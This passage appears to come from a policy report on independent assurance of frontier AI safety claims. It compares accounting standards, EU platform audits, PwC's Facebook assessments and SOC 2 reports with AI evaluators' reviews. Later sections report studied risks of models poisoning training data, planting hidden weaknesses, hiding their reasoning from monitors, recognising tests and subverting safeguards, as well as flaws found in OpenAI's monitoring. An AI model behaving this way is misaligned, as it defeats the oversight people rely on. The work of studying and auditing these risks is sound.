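An organisation such as METR can use ISAE 3000 if it follows rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own. The accountants' rules are ISQM 1, the international standard on how firms manage the quality of their work, and the parts of the IESBA code on assurance engagements. METR's report would have to name the rules it followed instead.

People can disagree about what counts as "demanding". An evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy might be stricter than Part 4B on outside business but weaker on the shareholdings of employees' families. The evaluator makes the comparison itself, so readers would have to check it or trust the evaluator. In the United States, an evaluator that wanted to report under the AICPA's standards would generally have to work through a licensed accounting firm.

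Sustainability assurance offers a possible model. IESBA (2025) published ethics standards for that field that are as demanding as those for financial audits and apply to all assurers, including non-accountants. Similar standards for AI would let readers hold METR and Deloitte to the same rules. IESBA could reuse much of the text, but it would have to decide how to treat firms that sell the models they examine and experts who own shares in developers.

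### Who checks the assurer

The first check is inside the firm. ISQM 1 requires a firm to set quality objectives, including compliance with the independence rules, and to make someone responsible for meeting them. If the firm discovers it has broken an independence rule, it must end the relationship that caused the breach and consider whether it can still issue a report. It must also discuss the breach with whoever hired it or the client's board, and take steps to end the engagement if they are not satisfied with its response. These steps do not include telling the report's readers, who may have the strongest interest in knowing about the breach.

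External checks on assurers are weaker for AI safety claims than for financial audits. In American peer review, one accounting firm examines a sample of another's engagements, usually every three years. The sample might not include an AI engagement, and the reviewer might not know how to judge one. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspects audits of public companies, so a voluntary opinion on a safety report would ordinarily fall outside its inspections. A specialist evaluator that is not an accounting firm may face no outside inspection at all. Established assurance markets also have quality problems. The Journal of Accountancy reports accountants' warnings that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity.

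Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The non-profit could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker showing each developer's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

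Inspections would change the incentive in the earlier example. Suppose the new body re-examined one engagement in five and recognised 80% of the wrongly clean opinions among them. It would then catch 16% of all wrongly clean opinions. Combined with the existing 5% chance of exposure, this would raise the firm's chance of discovery to about 20% (1 − 0.95 × 0.84). The cost of exposure needed to keep a purely self-interested firm honest would fall from $80 million to about $20 million.

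The body that inspects assurers could have independence problems of its own. Its inspectors would probably come from the same small group of experts as the assurers and the developers' own staff, and some would hope to work for an assurer or developer later. Cooling-off periods would reduce that problem but make recruitment harder. The body could also publish its inspection reports, including the evidence behind each criticism, so that outsiders could see whether it treated some firms more gently than others.

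Creating such a body would probably take legislation, but independent checking could start earlier. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. A developer could help by agreeing, before an engagement begins, that a second assurer may later inspect the first assurer's working papers, provided the two have no business ties.

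## Earlier engagements on online platforms, privacy and data security

Assurers have examined technology companies on subjects that resemble AI safety. Auditors check large online platforms in the EU every year, PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the US government, and thousands of companies buy SOC 2 reports on their data security. All this work has a public record of successes and failures, which assurance opinions on frontier AI models do not yet have.

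### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance. Some duties are simple, such as naming a contact point for the authorities, but Articles 34 and 35 set a much broader one, which is to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. An AI developer does something similar when it assesses the risks of its own model under a safety framework.

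The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Auditors must give reasonable assurance and analyse audit risk for each duty, considering inherent, control and detection risk, the three factors in the risk model for M-4. Audit risk is the risk of any incorrect conclusion, so it includes wrongly finding a compliant platform in breach, which engagement risk under ISAE 3000 does not.

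For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it used or recommends improvements that do not change the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, however minor the duty. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion on each has about a 95% chance of a negative overall opinion (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). Readers would learn little from an overall opinion that is negative for almost every platform. A developer with a long safety framework would have the same problem, so an assurer examining claim C would do better to give a conclusion on each of the 14 requirements.

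### Who did the audits and what they found

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, whose reports came out in late 2024 (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Among the social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). Smaller firms carried out the other two, with FTI Consulting auditing X and Holistic AI auditing Wikipedia (Tech Policy Press).

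Every report in that round except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, Compact (2026) notes. The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions, one positive (Stripchat, an adult site) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The conclusions on individual duties were much more favourable:

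| Conclusions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes this as steady improvement. But the percentages add up to 100 each year, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Auditors mostly withheld conclusions where the Commission was already investigating a possible breach, so the figures probably overstate the platforms' compliance.

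The counts also depend on how auditors divide up the duties. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any platform in 2025, but its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty within the article. "Negative" can also mean several things. The key in the 2025 audit report on Google Play (Google, 2025) distinguishes non-compliance from partial compliance, and separates partial failures that the company has since fixed from those it has not.

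By 1 December 2026, some companies had published reports from the third round, but there was no complete count of the conclusions. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes several of them. FTI, which by then also audited AliExpress and Pornhub, was again critical. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but FTI found that the company had not shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products to be effective enough. FTI also found, for the second year running, that Pornhub was failing to protect minors.

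### Conclusions withheld during investigations

In its first audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main ones on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating them. EY explained that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The practice continued in 2026, when KPMG withheld conclusions on subjects including TikTok's protection of minors, and Deloitte excluded seven matters from its audit of Shein.

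Holznagel argues that nothing in the Act lets auditors skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. The auditors' reasoning is also hard to reconcile with ordinary assurance practice. An assurer needs sufficient appropriate evidence, not all the evidence that exists, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. An assurer would normally treat an open investigation as a warning sign and test more.

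FTI's first audit of X shows that an auditor could reach conclusions during a Commission investigation. The Commission had been investigating X's handling of systemic risks since December 2023, and FTI still gave negative conclusions on how X had assessed and reduced them. For example, X had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI found that X had treated this policy purely as a safeguard, without considering that it might also create risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never gave it to FTI. Holznagel points out that X may have complied less than other platforms, so the negative conclusions don't prove that FTI was stricter than other auditors.

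X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), written under ISAE 3000, gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation. BDO called its overall opinion "Negative" but explained that it would have been "Positive with comments" without those provisions. Under the Commission's regulation, a negative overall opinion requires at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had reached none. BDO lacked evidence, which under ISAE 3000 leads to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer. A reader who looked only at the label would think BDO had found X in breach of the law.

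In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, partly because its public database of advertisements lacked essential data. BDO had withheld a conclusion on some provisions, including the rules on that database.

An AI assurer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a regulator began investigating whether M-4's developer had skipped required tests. If the assurer withheld its conclusion on claim C until the investigation and any appeals were over, readers might wait years for an opinion on the requirements they most wanted checked. A law could instead require a conclusion based on the available evidence, with a paragraph disclosing the investigation. It could also make it harder to replace a critical assurer quietly, by requiring a developer that changes assurers to publish its reasons and let the departing firm reply.

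### Procedures and behaviour

Critics' main complaint is that auditors checked the platforms' procedures more thoroughly than their conduct. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that, on systemic risk, auditors mostly asked whether a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard and had the right policies. For example, a platform must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none of the three identified a particular feature that should have been assessed before launch. That would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

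The 2025 results show the same pattern. According to KPMG, 87% of the services received a positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, but only 32% did on assessing the risks and 30% on reducing them. Most of the rest received comments, and only 5% received a negative conclusion on assessing risks and 9% on reducing them. But 43% received a negative conclusion on the much narrower duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors probably found more breaches of the notification rule because they are easier to identify, since platforms are unlikely to be so much better at managing risks to society than at sending notifications.

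Under the Commission's regulation, auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses. In its report on Facebook, EY copied the wording of the law, added management's definitions where there were any, and left legal interpretation to Facebook. For example, management defined posting illegal content "frequently" as seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. The reports at least made such definitions public, but an auditor that accepts them is checking whether Facebook followed its own reading of the law.

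DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms assessed compliance with the rule about labelling influencers' advertisements. It finds that they judged all eight platforms compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Readers could not have learned of these differences from the conclusions alone.

### Auditing recommender systems

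Recommender systems are the algorithms that choose and rank what each user sees. They are probably the part of these platforms most like an AI model, because they are complex, change often and behave differently for different users.

In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance about how the platform had designed its algorithms, how they worked or how it monitored them. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently or as intended, but Holznagel argues that this is a reason to examine them.

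The reports on X and YouTube show how much the depth of the work could vary. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions the main factors its recommender system uses, and to let users change any options. For X, BDO describes asking staff, reading the terms and public documentation, and checking that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. These checks are good evidence that X published an explanation and offered a choice, but weak evidence that the explanation was true, because BDO does not describe comparing it with how the system ranked posts. EY did more at YouTube, where it inspected the system's code and documentation and found that they matched the public explanation. Neither firm's checks show what either platform's system recommended to users.

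An auditor can also miss a failure by checking only that a feature exists. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that when users chose this option on Facebook, the choice did not last. EY did not raise this as a problem, though an auditor could have noticed it by choosing the option and reopening the app the next day.

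In 2024, between 13% and 25% of services received a negative conclusion on recommender systems, depending on the provision. In 2025, none did. KPMG says that platforms now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations but often give too little detail about their relative weight. The change in conclusions probably reflects better disclosure, but it does not show that the recommendations became safer.

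The auditors can fairly reply that they followed the rules. Unless auditors have reasonable doubts or think tests are necessary, the regulation does not require them to test how well a platform meets a duty. The first auditors also had no settled benchmarks for systemic risk, and a court might have disagreed with any they invented. But the regulation also directs auditors to consider whether safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and it is hard to see how anyone could judge effectiveness from a policy document.

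Platform auditors had a legal right to the data, systems and staff they needed, which many AI evaluators would like to have. Access alone did not lead them to test the systems thoroughly, so a law on AI assurance would probably have to specify the tests as well as grant access. For M-4, it could require the assurer to rerun a sample of dangerous-capability evaluations and attack the misuse classifier, even if the developer's documentation showed no problems. Such tests might be easier on a model than on a recommender system, because an assurer can give M-4 the same 40 tasks again but cannot easily recreate what a platform showed millions of people in the past.

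### ChatGPT's first audit

These audits will soon cover an AI assistant. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive this designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers users' queries, including by searching the web (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties apply from the end of December 2026.

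Under the Commission's regulation, the first audit period starts four months after the company is notified, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of that date. The first audit of ChatGPT should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027. The regulation also mentions chat functions based on large language models. Auditors must first examine the company's controls, then choose tests according to how strong those controls are. They can include tests in simulated environments.

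The audit will cover some matters that also appear in safety reports, such as users' mental well-being and public security. But it concerns a service offered in the EU, so readers would learn little from it about a model that only OpenAI's staff use. It also might not test whether the model behind ChatGPT had crossed a danger threshold in OpenAI's own framework. If the conclusion is positive, some people could wrongly take "ChatGPT passed its EU audit" to mean that the model is safe in general.

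### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012, Facebook agreed to an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after complaints about its handling of users' data. The order required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy practices every two years, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained several of the reports under freedom-of-information law. Facebook hired PwC to carry out the assessments.

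Facebook's management described its privacy programme in a written assertion and stated that the programme's controls met or exceeded the order's requirements. For the assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC (2018) questioned staff, observed the controls and inspected records. It concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to provide reasonable assurance of protecting users' information, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion" (quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*). PwC had used the same wording in its 2013 assessment.

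That sentence used "reasonable assurance" in an unusual way, to describe how well Facebook's controls protected privacy. In ISAE 3000, the term describes how sure the assurer is of its conclusion. A reader could easily have taken the phrase as PwC's own promise that users' data was safe.

In March 2018, the public learned how much data Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained from Facebook. An app had collected data on the people who used it and their friends, 87 million Facebook users in all. The collection began in 2014, so part of it fell within the previous assessment period. But Facebook learned of it in late 2015, well within the period for which PwC gave its clean opinion.

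### What went wrong at Facebook

PwC may have done poor work. One could expect an assessor of privacy controls to ask for a list of known incidents and investigate the largest. MIT Technology Review reported that nobody outside knew whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC's evidence was inadequate if it never asked, and its judgement was poor if it knew about the incident and thought it immaterial. If Facebook's management hid the incident, most of the blame belongs to Facebook. The Daily Herald reported that heavy redactions hide what PwC examined, so the published report does not show which of these happened.

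The criteria were also loose, since the order required a comprehensive privacy programme but left Facebook to design most of the controls. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto argued in 2018 that Facebook had not met the order's requirements, because the settings that let people restrict access to their data were hard to find. PwC had examined Facebook and reached a favourable conclusion. There would have been less room for disagreement if the order had specified how prominent those settings must be.

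Management's choice of assertions looks like the most serious weakness, although the redactions make it impossible to be sure. PwC's opinion depended on the programme as Facebook described it. If the programme contained no control over what app developers did with data after receiving it, every control could have worked while the data still reached a political consultancy. The FTC seems to have seen a similar problem. When it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, its new order barred the assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions and gave the FTC power to approve and remove the assessor.

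M-4's developer could make the same mistake with claim C. Suppose its 14 requirements cover its own employees and direct customers, but not companies that resell access to M-4. A reseller could remove the usage limits and let criminals run thousands of attacks, and the developer would still deserve a clean opinion on all 14 requirements. An assurer could reduce this risk by asking for a list of every serious incident in the period and checking whether any requirement should have prevented each one. If none should have, the criteria probably have a gap. The developer's management could also confirm in writing that the list was complete, so that hiding an incident would be a clear falsehood.

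The FTC was an intended user of Facebook's assessments from the start, whereas a voluntary opinion on an AI safety report may not be intended for any regulator. Having the FTC as a user did not help much, perhaps because the agency relied so heavily on a firm that Facebook had chosen. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, said of such oversight that "we've been trying to do it on the cheap". An assurer's report is of little use to a regulator that lacks the staff to question it.

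### How SOC 2 reports work

SOC 2 reports are narrower than either of these engagements and far more common. A cloud provider can show one report to all its customers, who then don't have to send their own inspectors.

In a SOC 2 engagement, management first describes the system and asserts that its controls meet the relevant trust services criteria. The report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to include other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. The accountant lists each test and any exceptions, so a customer can see, for example, that two of 25 former employees kept their passwords for a week after leaving.

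The criteria mostly describe outcomes, and the company designs its own controls to achieve them. To show that it restricts access to M-4's weights, the developer might have a manager review the list of authorised people every quarter. In a six-month Type 2 examination, the accountant would expect two reviews and could check whether the manager had removed people who no longer needed access.

This method would suit many claims about the security of model weights. It would also suit the part of claim B about whether the classifier was running, since that is a control operating over a period. It would be of little use for claim A, because the trust services criteria do not cover dangerous capabilities. The developer also sets the system's boundaries, so a SOC 2 report on the public version of M-4 might leave out the research computers that hold another copy of the weights, even though a thief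 could steal the weights from there.

### Fast, cheap reports

Companies now routinely need a SOC 2 report to do business, and many want one as quickly and cheaply as possible. Software can save time on dull work by collecting settings and screenshots automatically. But the pressure for fast, cheap reports prompted the accountants' warnings, mentioned earlier, about the quality of high-volume SOC work.

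Testing fewer items can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose 5% of a company's former employees still have working passwords. An accountant who checks 25 former employees at random has about a 28% chance of finding no problem (0.95²⁵). One who saves time by checking only five has about a 77% chance. Both may issue a clean opinion in almost the same words, and a customer who only wants to know whether the supplier "has a SOC 2" will not read the list of tests. This makes it hard for the more careful accountant to charge a higher fee.

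Peer review is supposed to limit this. The AICPA instructs peer reviewers to include at least one SOC engagement when they inspect a firm that issues SOC reports, so that this work doesn't escape review by chance. A similar rule would be useful for AI, where a voluntary opinion on a safety report might otherwise never be reviewed. But one engagement is a small sample. If a firm issues 400 reports a year and 40 are seriously deficient, a reviewer who picks one at random has a 10% chance of choosing a deficient one. Picking ten would raise the chance of finding at least one to about 65%.

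Frontier AI assurance will not become a mass market soon, because there are few frontier developers. A reviewer could inspect every opinion on a frontier safety report each year, which would be impossible for SOC 2 reports. The pressure on price could still appear if customers or governments began to require an opinion without caring what it contained. A developer would then have a strong reason to buy the cheapest opinion that met the requirement, and companies that build products on its models might ask only for the certificate.

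## Current third-party reviews of developers' safety claims

Specialist evaluators such as METR examine some frontier developers' safety claims. Their methods come from model testing rather than accounting, so their reviews only partly meet the definition of an assurance engagement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among that industry body's member companies, lists three purposes that outside assessors can serve. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, for example by rerunning an evaluation whose score fell just below a danger threshold. Confirmation is close to an attestation engagement. In robustness work, the assessor uses its own methods to test the model, which could form part of a direct engagement. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which an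 accountant would probably call consulting.

OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. Such a team can find problems that nobody thought to look for. But if nobody sets the criteria in advance, readers can't tell what result would have counted as a failure.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. At each higher level, the auditor has more time and access and uses more methods, and so can rule out more ways its conclusions could be wrong.

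| Level | Time and access | Main methods | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months. The auditor sends requests to several versions of a model and sees some non-public documents. | Private tests, limited attacks on the model, a few staff interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
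| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least. The auditor sees some of the model's internals and the company's decision records. | Repeating a sample of the developer's tests, extensive attacks, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with full access to all models and to internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring systems; collusion between several parties |
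| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, including access to hardware and unannounced inspections | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if significant investment began soon.

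"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the developers closest to the state of the art. If five developers each released four models a year, AAL-1 audits of all 20 would cost $6 million to $12 million. Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than funding the audits.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance" but define it by the auditor's time and access, while ISAE 3000 defines limited assurance by engagement risk and procedures. More time and access do not always allow a higher level of assurance under ISAE 3000. An assurer might be able to give reasonable assurance on claim A in only three weeks, by re-scoring M-4's 40 answers and checking that no runs are missing. Another team could spend a year inside the developer and still be unable to give even limited assurance that M-4 is "safe", because that claim has no suitable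 criteria.

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Under ISAE 3000, such statements cannot replace other evidence. If a safety claim depends mainly on what the developer says about its training, an AAL-1 audit of that claim could therefore fall short of what accountants call limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

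### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR's review of a report on sabotage by Anthropic's models was reportedly one of the first AAL-1 audits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered routes such as poisoning the training data of future models or planting hidden weaknesses in code. The conclusion rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

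METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. It also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", similar to the written representations accountants request from clients. One item was that Anthropic had shared all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities.

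Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An assurer that found such an error would have to reconsider how far to trust the other answers. METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it finished its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

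METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals without writing the reasoning down, in which case the tests would not reveal it. METR also thought Anthropic had understated how misleading its tests could be if the model recognised them as tests. Despite these disagreements, METR considered significant sabotage risk unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

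Nobody paid METR for the review. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR does get significant free use of AI companies' models.

Measured against the IAASB's five elements, the review does well on everything except criteria:

| Element | METR's 2025 review |
|---|---|
| Three parties | Mostly present. Anthropic is the responsible party and METR the practitioner, but METR does not name the intended users. |
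| Subject matter | Present. The subject is the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic's report is the subject matter information. |
| Criteria | Mostly missing. METR graded Anthropic's information and reasoning on its own scale, and set no threshold for "very low" risk. |
| Evidence | Substantial but uneven. METR saw confidential documents and questioned staff, but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. |
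| Written report | Present, with a clear conclusion and detailed reasons, but no stated level of assurance. |

METR agrees in its summary that the risk is "low", but in its detailed assessment it agrees that the risk is "very low". Without a threshold, an accountant would have difficulty telling whether these are different findings.

Like claim D, Anthropic's conclusion was a judgement about catastrophic risk. An accountant would probably have reported only on how Anthropic reached it, but METR told readers whether it agreed. METR's opinion is more useful than a report on the process to someone deciding how worried to be, although another evaluator with the same evidence might have reached a different opinion.

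### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. If an assurer had examined that claim separately and found the evidence equally thin, it would have had to qualify or disclaim its conclusion.

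METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is legitimate, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. An assurer working before the release would have needed stronger evidence from tests to reach the same conclusion with the same confidence.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, an arrangement METR wants to end. Readers therefore cannot assume they see every review, as with voluntary assurance reports. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant and six minor criticisms. METR (2026) published both versions of its review, so readers can see what changed. Readers of a financial audit rarely learn which errors the client corrected before publication.

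In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report's section on the risks of automated AI research, so these reviews are becoming regular.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to run pilot assessments inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

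| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
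| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work looks most like consulting, since it mainly aims to help OpenAI improve its models. Transluce's work could be useful to a future assurer because it examines the tests themselves, much as an assurance practitioner checks the devices used to measure emissions.

Apollo's plan comes closest to an assurance engagement because it starts from a list of claims that evidence could confirm or refute:

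1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong evaluations and attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but reading a sample of sessions could not fully confirm it. If Apollo read 29,956 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 10,000 contained one. That would still allow almost 1,000 sessions with attempts among ten million. The calculation assumes that Apollo would recognise any attempt it saw, which depends on the fourth claim being true.

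Apollo will publish two reports. It can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms resemble the accountants' rules on written representations.

Other terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI are weaker. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo speaks to, whereas METR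 could privately contact staff at Anthropic.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises these restrictions and notes that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. The terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so nobody will examine the equivalent of claim C.

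GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which a group of AI governance researchers published that same September, sets a higher standard. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrain them, and the models' alignment. OpenAI's agreements touch on monitoring and alignment, but Apollo's four months would be only the start of the continuous assessment GovAI recommends.

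None of the four evaluators seems to have published a report under the agreements by the end of November 2026. Judging by an earlier pilot, the public might see little of their findings. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

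### How evaluators and accountants differ

Evaluators test AI models in more depth than accountants have tested recommender systems when auditing online platforms. METR's most important criticisms of Anthropic concerned whether a model could recognise that it was being tested or reason without leaving a visible record. Someone who only knew how to inspect records would probably not raise either point.

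Accountants might be stricter than METR about how a developer presents its evidence. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to argue that the model could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. It wrote that none of the 16 participants thought this possible within three months. Five of them had first said that it was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had disclosed this elsewhere, and METR classed the wording as a minor issue because it was very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. An assurer examining only the claim about the survey might well have called the omission material, because it concerned nearly a third of the participants.

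Evaluators sometimes state conclusions that sound like limited assurance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that it "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. This comparison does not establish whether the older models were safe enough. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last, and evaluators did not consider that increase substantial, ten successive models could all receive this conclusion while the risk rose to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

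Results are also hard to compare across evaluators, partly because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, there are no technical standards for frontier capability evaluations. Even METR's two sabotage reviews used different labels for flawed but tolerable reasoning, "non-critical" in 2025 and "significant issue(s)" in 2026, though the definitions were nearly the same. A reader who compared only the labels could think that Anthropic's reasoning had got worse. Assessing several developers in the same exercise, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report, is a partial remedy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

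Accountants generally risk more than evaluators do when they give a careless opinion. A licensed accountant can face professional discipline and, depending on local law, a lawsuit. An evaluator mainly risks its reputation and future access to models, and fear of losing access could make it too lenient. The legal agreement METR describes in its reviews is a nondisclosure agreement, which protects Anthropic and not the reader. Brundage and colleagues want to protect auditors from some legal risks, but only if the auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

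### Evaluators' evidence with an assurer's opinion

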